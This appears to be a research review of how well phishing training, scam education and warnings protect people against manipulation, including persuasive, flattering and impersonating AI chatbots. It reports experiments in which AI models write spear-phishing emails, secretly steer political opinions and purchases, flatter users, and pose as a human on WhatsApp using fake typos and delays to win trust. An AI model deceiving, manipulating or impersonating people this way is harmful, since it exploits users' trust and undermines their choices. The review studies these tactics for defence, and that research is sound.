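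This is the opposite of what near transfer would predict. An employee who had just seen a lesson about an urgent email should have been especially good at spotting the next urgent one. The lesson may have failed to overcome an existing weakness. For example, someone who loves a bargain might click on every fake discount. The adjustments account for people's general readiness to click better than for their weakness for particular lures.

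The lesson pages varied between campaigns, and some seemed to work much better than others. After a page with none of the features the researchers recorded, people who had clicked were 6.2 percentage points more likely to click next time. The increase was only 1.3 points when the page named the emotion or mental shortcut that the email had exploited, and almost zero when the page also asked people to report suspicious emails. Marking the warning signs on a copy of the email seemed to make repeat clicking slightly more likely.

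This is encouraging for lessons about manipulation, but the pages were not assigned at random. Only six of the 17 campaigns used a page about emotions or mental shortcuts, and the emails in all six appealed to curiosity. People who clicked on curiosity emails were less likely to click again anyway. These pages still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but the six campaigns may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

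### When the usual cues disappear

Many phishing lessons tell people to look for spelling mistakes and generic greetings. A language model can remove both, and it makes spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person) much cheaper.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of email in an experiment with 101 people. Ordinary phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. Personalised emails had a click rate of 54% when human experts wrote them, 54% when an AI system did all the work, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's output. The system's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases. The groups, of about 25 people each, were too small to prove that the AI was as good as the experts. The click rates first appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated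 Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), so they describe models that are now well out of date.

A much larger field experiment found a smaller effect. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested automated spear phishing on about 7,700 people. According to a blog post by the training company Phishing Tackle, 10.0% of recipients clicked on the AI's personalised emails, compared with 4.1% for generic emails written by people and 24.2% for personalised emails that people wrote by hand for a group of 100.

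*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), the newest controlled study, examines which details make phishing emails more persuasive. In it, 180 working Americans judged phishing emails that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. When the model was given only where they worked, participants said they would open the link 32% of the time. When it was also given their name, job title, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project, the figure was 43%. Every email was simulated phishing, and participants knew this, so these percentages are useful for comparing the emails but not for predicting real clicks.

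The participants' explanations suggest that people notice the details and the channel when an email is well written. They found an email convincing when its details fitted their work, and recognized it as phishing when the details were wrong, as when it asked about lesson plans and the recipient didn't write any. In 58 of the 62 comments about the channel, participants gave it as a reason for suspicion, often because the request would normally have come by phone or through a program such as Microsoft Teams. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise reports that people found AI-written emails less suspicious when they seemed more personal.

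None of these experiments included training, so they can't show how much protection a lesson would lose. But teaching people that clumsy writing is the sign of a fake could do harm, because they may then assume a well-written email is safe. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching people that personal details don't prove a message is genuine, and that they should check a request through a contact or website they already know. The advice about personal details also applies to companion apps, where users supply those details themselves.

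### Lessons about scams and sales tactics

Some fraud education covers the tactics behind a pitch as well as its appearance. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) gave almost 2,000 American adults a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The lesson described five tactics: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving small gifts that make people feel obliged.

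Immediately afterwards, people rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a legitimate one. The average for the frauds was 5.4 without a lesson, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text. Interest in the legitimate offer fell much less, from 5.1 to 4.8 after the video and 4.5 after the text.

Six months later, people who had received a single lesson were about as interested in the frauds as those who had received none. Half of the trained people had been assigned a reminder after three months, which repeated the lesson in the other format. Those assigned the reminder rated the frauds at 5.2, compared with 5.8 for people without any lesson, and were no less interested in the legitimate offers. The results were similar for offers nobody had seen before, so what people learned carried over to new pitches.

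The repetition may not explain the benefit, because people who got the reminder had seen a lesson three months before the final test, while the others had last seen one six months before. The effect of a single lesson might also have lasted three months, but Burke and colleagues didn't test people at that point. The benefit was also small. Even people who got the reminder were more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate offers, which they rated at 4.6. Nearly all the benefit went to people with more financial knowledge and higher scores on cognitive tests.

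Phone-scam tips had a worse result in Kenya. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, showed 1,000 people a mix of scam texts and genuine ones from banks and phone companies. Halfway through, half of them read common tips from banks and phone companies, such as watching for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN. The tips raised the share of scams that people judged correctly by 8 percentage points from 69%, but lowered the share of genuine messages they judged correctly by 9 points from 71%, or by 7 points when people earned money for correct answers.

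These figures imply that the tips made people more likely to call messages scams, but no better at telling scams from genuine messages (d' stayed at about 1.0). People also became more confident in their answers. Their mistakes increased on genuine messages that contained the features the tips warned about. The advice might have worked better if banks had stopped sending texts that look like scams.

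In Robb and Wendel's experiment, the interactive group practised on genuine messages and learned after each guess whether it was right. That may be why they came to trust genuine messages more, while the Kenyan participants trusted them less, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A warning about one scam can help against another. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, describe an experiment by Scheibe and colleagues (2014) with 895 past victims of fraud. Volunteers phoned them to warn about the scam the researchers would later test, to warn about a different scam, or to ask what they liked on television. Two or four weeks later, the participants received a mock version of the tested scam. Both warnings made people less susceptible. The warning about the tested scam led to more outright refusals, but its effect seemed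 to weaken with time, while the effect of the other warning didn't. Both the warnings and the mock scam came by phone, so this is evidence of transfer between lures in the same channel.

### Romance fraud

Of the common scams, romance fraud is the most similar to a warm AI impostor, but none of the training described above dealt with it, and the related evidence is limited. Jensen and colleagues studied a Danish bank that sent a warning to clients over 40 through its online banking portal in September 2020. They compared fraud among older and younger clients before and after the message and found no detectable effect. However, only 11 of the 247 fraud cases were romance fraud, and the message warned about callers who pose as police or tax authorities and ask for log-in details, which is very different from what a victim of romance fraud experiences.

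The Danish result is more relevant to near transfer. Phone calls to steal log-in details were the most common fraud, accounting for 149 of the cases. The warning described them fairly exactly but had no visible effect, though many clients may never have read it.

Victims' accounts suggest why general knowledge might fail once a scammer has gained someone's trust. *Mental States*, an interview study of scam victims in general, reports that just over half had seen a warning from the payment platform while sending the money. Some assumed it was a routine notice or a bug. About 12% of the victims asked the scammer about it. A romance fraud victim would have even more reason to ask, because the scammer may be the person she confides in most.

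A lesson for romance fraud would therefore have to prepare people for a stage when they no longer think of the other person as a stranger. The rule of talking to somebody else before sending money could work, because people can follow it without recognising any deception. But they have to be willing to tell whoever they talk to about the relationship.

### What this predicts for a chatbot

If training only works against threats that use the same cues and channel as the lesson, a course on addresses and links should give people almost no protection against a companion app. For example, Robb and Wendel's trained participants opened more email headers, which chat windows don't have.

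Shared cues can't explain all the results, though. The trained group improved more on a fake Red Cross email than on fake Social Security emails, and Scheibe and colleagues found that a warning about a different scam still helped. But in both cases people faced an unexpected approach from someone who wanted something, which could have reminded them of the lesson. A companion app provides no such reminder, so ordinary phishing training probably gives little or no protection on such an app, although this prediction goes well beyond what anyone has tested.

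Lessons about motives and tactics have a better chance of carrying over than lessons about cues such as spelling mistakes, which a scammer can avoid. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, which concerns training through a voice assistant, argues for teaching the principles of influence, such as authority, liking and returning favours, because they don't depend on how an email is formatted. Someone who understands why a salesperson gives out free gifts could recognise the same tactic in a phone call or a chat. Results from Burke and colleagues support teaching tactics, as do results from phishing lessons that named an emotion or mental shortcut. But Burke and colleagues tested people on written investment offers, and the phishing lessons were tested only on more emails. A stronger test would teach one group about cues and another about motives, then compare how they respond to a persuasive chatbot.

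How well a lesson about motives carries over probably also depends on who controls the AI. Asking "What does this person want from me?" should help against a romance scammer, who will eventually want money. It could also help with a shop's chatbot, since most people know that shops want to sell things. With a companion app, the user would have to think about the company behind the character, which wants to keep him talking. The question works worst with a general-purpose assistant whose flattery nobody intended. A user who looks for a motive there may reasonably find none, and so trust the assistant more.

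## Do warnings weaken persuasion by a chatbot?

Warnings can weaken persuasion by a chatbot, at least within a single conversation. In experiments on political opinions, people who had read that an AI can have motives of its own, or had seen the chatbot's instructions, changed their minds much less, by roughly half on some estimates. But in a large shopping experiment, a warning and labels made little difference, and most people still chose the books a chatbot was promoting. Just telling people that they were talking to an AI had no visible effect, because they already knew.

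No chatbot in these experiments had weeks to build a relationship, though, and every warning came shortly before the persuasion or during it.

### Political opinions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared identity disclosure, which tells people they are talking to an AI, with intent disclosure, which also tells them what the AI is trying to persuade them of. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers instructed the model to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing that aim. They chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in an earlier experiment, so that there would be some persuasion for a warning to reduce.

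One group saw no notice. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the European Commission's label for AI-generated content, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group's card also had the words "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Below that, the card showed which policy the chatbot would promote, that it was instructed to hide its aim, and part of its instructions. The banner in their chat repeated that the chatbot's job was to change their opinion.

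Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The experiment was large enough that the label is unlikely to have had an effect bigger than about 2 points. People noticed the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information. In the group without a notice, 98% also knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

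The intent disclosure made people more likely to argue back. About 15% of those given the disclosure wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" in the chat, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. People given the disclosure also rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, though they weren't significantly angrier. This fits Friestad and Wright's idea that a tactic's meaning changes once people recognise it.

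People who already supported a policy argued back less, which suggests that defences may be weaker against flattery, where the chatbot mostly agrees with the user. However, the disclosure seemed to increase arguing back by a similar amount regardless of people's initial views.

It is unclear which part of the disclosure reduced persuasion. The disclosure covered the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal that aim, and the concealment may have put people off more than the aim did. About a fifth of the group didn't remember the disclosure correctly afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in, compared with 6.7 points for the group as a whole.

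A much vaguer warning also helped. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand gave some participants a warning of fewer than 60 words. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can have motives besides informing people, and that "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." It didn't mention the particular chatbot they were about to use.

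In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle of the scale. In the second experiment, some people read an additional sentence saying which answer the AI had been instructed to argue for.

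The general warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance. In the second experiment, a warning that also stated the chatbot's specific aim reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, which was not reliably better than the general warning. This matches Wood and Quinn's older findings.

The warnings clearly helped, but the size of their effect depends heavily on how the results are combined. Orchinik and Rand report an overall reduction of 48%, a reasonable estimate that averages the percentage reductions across 32 comparisons. Measured in points, the warnings removed about 2.1 from an average shift of 8.4, or about a quarter. Both estimates are imprecise because the average shift is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 16.3 points. Part of that shift may also not be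 persuasion, since people who start with extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time.

The housing experiment also came closest to testing emotional persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to use either facts or emotional appeals, but the result is largely inconclusive. Orchinik and Rand chart the warning's effect for each strategy but give a number only for the two combined, a 1.8-point reduction. They found no significant variation in the warning's effect across all 32 comparisons. But 30 of these came from the second experiment, which had only about 27 people per group, so random noise could easily hide a real difference between facts and emotions. An emotional argument about housing is also very different from a chatbot's affection.

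### Choosing books and hotels

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied what people choose rather than what they think. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. Software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books people saw, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The shopping assistant ran on one of five leading AI models.

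| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot with orders to promote them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot with orders to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% |

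The warning informed people that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and the labels showed which ones. With both, the share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. A fall of about 17 points would have halved the chatbot's influence, measured as the gap between the promoting chatbot and the neutral one. The warning and labels may therefore have a moderate benefit, but the result is evidence against one as large as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. The two groups also came from separate studies, one in January and one in February, so the comparison is less reliable than one between groups recruited together.

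One weakness of the labels helps to explain the result. The chatbot had information about them and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had prevented this by giving their chatbot no information about which notice a person had seen.

Second, the labels drew attention to the sponsored books, while much of the chatbot's influence may have come from how it described the other books. It often attached caveats to them or described them briefly and flatly. These tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did, but Salvi and colleagues didn't assign the tactics at random, so this is only a correlation.

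*AI Watchdog*, by Rachel Poonsiriwong and colleagues, compares a lesson given beforehand with an alert during the conversation. 150 Americans used GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points the chatbot used one of five tactics: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user hadn't asked about, or giving harmful advice. Participants then made a choice each time, and the researchers counted how often they went along with the chatbot.

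A control group of 30 people had no protection and complied 71.7% of the time. Two other groups of 30 first read a briefing that defined the five tactics. Compliance was 60.0% in the group that only read the briefing and 59.3% in the group that also had to write an example. The last two groups had no briefing. Instead, a separate program monitored the chat. When the program detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked, then an alert named the suspected tactic and displayed a question meant to make people think again. Compliance was 53.7% among people who could dismiss the alert and 63.0% among those who had to write a reply before continuing.

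Only the dismissible alert produced a statistically significant reduction, but the prebunking briefings probably helped a little too. Both narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and pooling the two briefed groups gives a reduction of about 12 points, with a rough margin of error of 8. The alert's advantage over the briefing was about 6 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of 30.

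The alert worked most clearly when people chose between two real hotels. The chatbot praised the one with the lower rating and the higher price, and people could check both facts through a link. Half of the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of the people who got dismissible alerts. The alerts also helped beyond this choice, since the share of people who followed the chatbot must have fallen by an average of about 16 points across the other nine choices to produce the overall result.

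Some of that benefit could come from people becoming more suspicious of the chatbot in general. The conversations also included choices after honest replies, but the compliance rate leaves these out, so we can't tell whether people who saw alerts also turned down more good suggestions. When people left the final choice in a task unanswered, the researchers counted this as resisting the chatbot. That could have exaggerated the benefit if alerts made people more likely to give up early.

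### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People per group | Warning | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | About 400 to 1,000 | General text about AI's motives, with the AI's aim added for some | Opinions moved 8.4 points | 2.1 points less, or 48% less on another measure |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 500 | Identity disclosure | Opinions moved 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
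| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 500 | Identity and intent disclosure | Opinions moved 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | About 400 | Warning and "Sponsored" labels | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
| *AI Watchdog* | 30 | Briefing beforehand | 71.7% compliance | 60.0% |
| *AI Watchdog* | 30 | Dismissible alert during the chat | 71.7% compliance | 53.7% |

One possible explanation is that warnings protect opinions better than they protect choices. People can easily hold an opinion steady on a 100-point scale, and those who know that a chatbot wants to change their mind may not like to admit that it succeeded. Orchinik and Rand partly guarded against this in their housing experiment by asking people how they would donate $100, but they averaged that answer with four others. This can't be the whole explanation, because the alert in *AI Watchdog* did change choices,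 including the choice of hotel.

The chatbot's role may also matter. In the political experiments, it was a campaigner and often an opponent. People readily argue back in a political discussion, but someone looking for a novel wants help and has little reason to argue with an assistant that seems to have found one. However, the chatbot in *AI Watchdog* was also an assistant, and people resisted it more when they had alerts.

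The warnings also differed in content. The political warnings concerned the AI's motives, and the alerts named a tactic. A "Sponsored" label identifies a product's status, and shoppers have seen thousands of them. This probably contributed to the weak result, although people in the shopping experiment were also told beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain books.

A more convincing explanation is that the sponsored books were no worse than the others. Software had picked them at random from books that matched the person's request, so a reader who knew about the sponsorship could sensibly take one anyway. The favoured hotel, by contrast, was worse on both rating and price, and anyone who checked could see that. Similarly, people who look for flaws in a one-sided case for a policy will usually find some. A warning may make people look harder, but that changes their decision only if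 they find a reason to change it. An experiment could test this by making the sponsored books worse than the rest and checking whether the same labels had a larger effect.

There is some evidence that the warned shoppers didn't fully understand what the chatbot was doing. After choosing a book, shoppers could keep it or take a dollar instead, and they could reconsider once the researchers had explained the experiment. After the explanation, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, both among shoppers who had seen the warning and labels and among those who hadn't. If the warned shoppers had already fully understood, fewer of them should have changed their minds.

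Sample size explains little of the disagreement. The shopping experiment had enough people to detect a halving of the chatbot's influence. *AI Watchdog* was small, but that is mainly a reason to doubt the exact size of its 18-point reduction, which has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

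Warnings can make people notice manipulation without helping them resist it. Among the book buyers, the warning and labels raised the share who said they had noticed bias from 22% to 40%, but had little effect on what people chose. The 60% who still reported no bias may have regarded sponsorship as ordinary advertising rather than as something that affected the chatbot's advice. *AI Watchdog* also cites an earlier shopping experiment in which people who recognized that an assistant was steering them often chose the promoted option anyway.

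Warnings can also reduce compliance without making people more likely to report manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. People shown dismissible alerts complied much less than the control group but flagged a similarly small share of the manipulative messages (4.3% compared with 3.7%). They may have seen no point in flagging a message that an alert had just marked. But in a survey afterwards, they also rated manipulation as no more present than the control group did, which is odd because they had seen about 13 alerts in 28 replies. Perhaps the alerts worked mostly by interrupting people before they accepted a suggestion.

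In the same experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested how well participants could tell true headlines from false ones. People with higher scores flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages (a correlation of 0.19) but complied about as often as everyone else. This is discouraging for training, because skill at judging headlines didn't noticeably protect people from a chatbot's steering, though the study was too small to rule out a slight reduction in compliance.

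Across all five groups, people flagged 4% of the flattering messages and accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with them. When the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories, they flagged 14% and accepted 73%. When it favoured a brand, they followed it only 29% of the time. The difference is worrying because flattery and claims of human feelings are the tactics closest to warm AI, but the choices weren't equivalent. The chatbot favoured a brand by promoting one of two named options, whereas a compliment came with a single suggestion, which might have been good and harmless to accept.

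In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, and their opinions changed less. This makes it plausible that awareness helps people resist, but the researchers measured awareness after opinions had changed or held firm, so they can't establish that awareness caused the resistance.

Evaluations of courses on AI manipulation should measure what people do. A quiz on the tactics in *AI Watchdog* could miss a real benefit, as with the alerts, or suggest a benefit that disappears when people have to choose, as with the "Sponsored" labels.

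### Whether any of this is training

None of these experiments tested training in the usual sense, because participants had almost nothing to remember. The intent disclosure stayed above and below the chat window, and the alerts appeared at the same time as manipulative replies. Orchinik and Rand's participants received the warning and then had the conversation in the same sitting.

The briefing in *AI Watchdog*, which covered five tactics in advance, was the closest thing to a lesson. One group also practised by writing an example, with no visible additional benefit. The whole session took only 30 to 40 minutes, so the study can't show whether anyone would have remembered the tactics a month later.

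The content of Orchinik and Rand's general warning, though, resembles a lesson. Readers learned a fact about language models and had to apply it to the chatbot themselves. They seem to have managed this, because naming the chatbot's actual aim made no detectable difference. The useful knowledge may therefore be simple enough to teach in a minute and general enough to cover many topics, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add it to a security course.

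The effect of a lesson on AI persuasion would probably fade over time unless something in the conversation reminded people of it. In the study by Burke and colleagues, the effect of a single lesson on investment fraud faded.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether a warning teaches a lasting skill. They could bring Orchinik and Rand's participants back after a month, give them a different persuasive chatbot without a warning, and see whether they resist it better than people who have never seen a warning. Until someone does this, the effect of an immediate warning is best treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of a short lesson with the same content, and ordinary phishing training should have even less effect.

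### Honest persuasion and repeated warnings

A warning that weakens all persuasion equally would also weaken good advice. *Just the Facts* (2026) provides some reassurance. It tested an AI that argues people out of conspiracy theories, which most of us would welcome. When the researchers told people that the AI would try to persuade them, belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. This was about 1.8 points less than in the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a reduction in belief 6.1 points smaller to one 2.5 points larger, so it is unlikely that the warning halved the AI's effect, but the result does not quite rule that out.

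The AI's success depended on its arguments. The only change that clearly weakened its effect was telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also relied on facts and evidence, yet their disclosure halved its effect, so warnings fall short of an ideal defence, which would hurt only weak arguments.

The topic could explain the difference. Most policies have reasonable arguments on both sides, so a person who looks for objections will find them. A believer in a conspiracy theory may have more trouble answering specific evidence against it. Orchinik and Rand similarly caution that their result may not apply to factual beliefs. The warnings also differed. People who saw the intent disclosure learned that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, which gave them more reason to be suspicious.

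A chatbot that relies on factual claims may still get many of them wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told their chatbot to persuade with information, using instructions from an earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. In that experiment, only 62% of GPT-4o's factual claims were accurate when it followed these instructions, compared with 78% when it followed others. The warning may have improved people's judgement by leading them to reject mainly the false claims, or it may only have made them more stubborn by leading them to discount everything. The change in their opinions doesn't show which happened.

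Orchinik and Rand found that their warnings lowered general trust in AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. But someone whose general trust in AI hasn't changed can still ignore good advice from a particular chatbot. Only a comparison between an honest chatbot and a misleading one could show whether warnings have this effect, and none of these experiments included one.

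People who saw the chatbot's instructions also found the methods of the campaign behind it less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction, while a dishonest campaign could avoid it by disclosing nothing.

Warnings may also become less effective as people get used to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this possibility, but nobody in these experiments saw the same warning on several different days. *AI Watchdog* cites computer security research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it, although varying its appearance slowed the decline. The email banners that worked well for Lain and colleagues were rare, with at most eight per employee in 15 months, whereas participants in *AI Watchdog* saw more than eight alerts in a single session.

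Many of those alerts were also mistaken. In the group with dismissible alerts, the dog barked at about 4 of the 18 replies that weren't meant to be manipulative, while human reviewers found manipulation in only about 2% of such replies. At the dog's rate, someone who received 28 honest replies from a companion app in an evening would see about six alerts, almost all of them false.

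## Does knowing help inside a relationship?

Knowing about manipulation probably helps less once someone is attached to the manipulator. People resent crude emotional pressure from a chatbot, but a gentler tactic can keep them talking without annoying them. A firm rule about money or big decisions may protect them better than trying to spot manipulative messages, because a manipulator's kind messages can be identical to a friend's. The evidence is again indirect and comes from research on persuasion, repeated use and deception.

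### How much warmth adds

A chatbot that knows a lot about its user isn't necessarily much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults in which AI models tried to change people's political opinions. Giving a model information about the person, such as their existing view and their reasons for it, increased the average opinion shift by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

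Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experiments' conditions. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and asks about people's own experiences, was probably the closest of the eight strategies to warmth, and it did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

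These results count against the idea that warmth is the main source of AI's persuasive power, at least in short political chats. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. By contrast, the chat histories that 237 users of the companion app Character.AI donated for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) contained about 100 messages per session and nearly 2,000 per person. Facts also matter less to the personal questions people discuss there, such as whether a man would be happier without his sister, than to questions about housing policy.

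A warm style may change how people feel about a chatbot more than what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

Wei and colleagues also tested a more intimate kind of personalisation by having 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In half the conversations, the chatbot received readings of the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. Before people knew about the readings, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.8 out of 7 when it had them and 2.3 when it didn't. Over the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without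 them.

Halfway through, the researchers told all the participants about the sensing. Persuasiveness ratings fell, but opinions moved about as much as before. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the readings but couldn't tell how. Knowing about a technique may therefore make people think less of the persuader without helping them resist.

However, everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, so the change in ratings could have come from tiredness or practice. The study had 24 participants, so it could also have missed a moderate protective effect. The readings themselves may not have made the chatbot persuasive, because it also asked fewer questions when it had them and was told to adapt only in those conversations.

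### What changes with repeated contact

Familiarity seems to matter more than personal knowledge in making people feel close to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, at about the same rate with every version. Average closeness rose from about 3.9 to 4.5 with the version that had no personal information.

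People also became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, and by the end they found it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from one. They knew throughout that they were talking to software. But the study had no group that didn't use AI, so answering the same questions every day could have caused some of these changes.

At first, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that new users may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know things about them. This can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had no information about users to recall on the first day. Its instructions also differed from those of the version without personal information, and this difference may have put people off.

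Telling people about AI's risks may do little to offset this growing familiarity. In an older trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (2024), information about the risks didn't change people's trust in AI. The organisation concluded that exposure to a chatbot affects attitudes more than knowledge does. One null result is too little evidence for that conclusion, though it fits the pattern in the five-day study.

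Flattery from an AI weakens people's preference for confiding in friends and family, beyond the effect of familiarity with the AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks or had no AI. People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout.

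The researchers' analysis linked 59% of this difference to people feeling understood. Greater certainty about their own views didn't explain it. This kind of analysis can't prove what caused the change, but it suggests a problem for training. A lesson on AI flattery would naturally warn that agreement doesn't show that a chatbot is accurate, but someone who returns to a chatbot because she feels understood can accept that warning and still return.

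Feeling good after a conversation is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot is helping. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI. People felt more positive at first, but the benefit shrank with repeated conversations. After a month, the relationship-seeking behaviour had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional issues ended with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

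Average effects this small don't rule out serious harm to a few people. Long trials can also lose the most informative participants. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), 981 of the 2,539 people who signed up for a 28-day trial completed it.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice

People often act on personal advice from a chatbot, even after a single conversation and a warning to be careful. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

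The researchers later enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and three AI models. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a Japanese summary by ぱふぅ家のホームページ, reports that 75% to 79% of those who sought advice followed it, compared with 55.4% of the control group. More than 65% said they had followed the advice even when its consequences were serious or hard to reverse.

In the original trial, Luettgau and colleagues told all participants that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. Most followed it anyway. Because all of them received this notice, the trial can't show whether even more people would have followed the advice without it.

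The advice was mostly sound, and a filter replaced the few replies that looked dangerous, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of people would follow harmful advice. People also reported their own behaviour, and some may have counted things they would have done anyway. More than half of the control group said they had acted on a suggestion from a chat about hobbies. Akbulut and colleagues cite another experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly, so people exercise some judgement.

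In the original trial, 77.7% of people followed advice from a chatbot with access to their personal details. Even when the chatbot had no personal details, 73.6% did, so the gain from personalisation was again small.

### A week of messages from a hidden AI

An AI that poses as a person can build trust over a week of ordinary messages. Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers that they would message two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, but one of the two was an AI agent. Both partners followed an agenda based on romance-baiting playbooks, though they kept the conversation platonic.

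The agent's designers tried to make it seem human. It split long replies into short messages, added small typos, waited before answering and went offline overnight. It also sometimes restarted the conversation after a long silence.

The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The difference in trust was clearest for emotional trust, while ratings of reliability didn't differ significantly. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human.

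A difference of six people is weak evidence about how much better an AI would do. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the human, and one app may have been more appealing. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs, so they may have been less skilled and motivated than professional scammers. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study dropped out. A week is also short for a romance scam, and installing a free app is very different from handing over savings.

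Even so, the experiment shows that an AI could keep up a human persona for a week and get some people to do what it asked. Of the few volunteers who became suspicious, nearly all accepted an innocent explanation. For example, when the agent forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the person accepted this.

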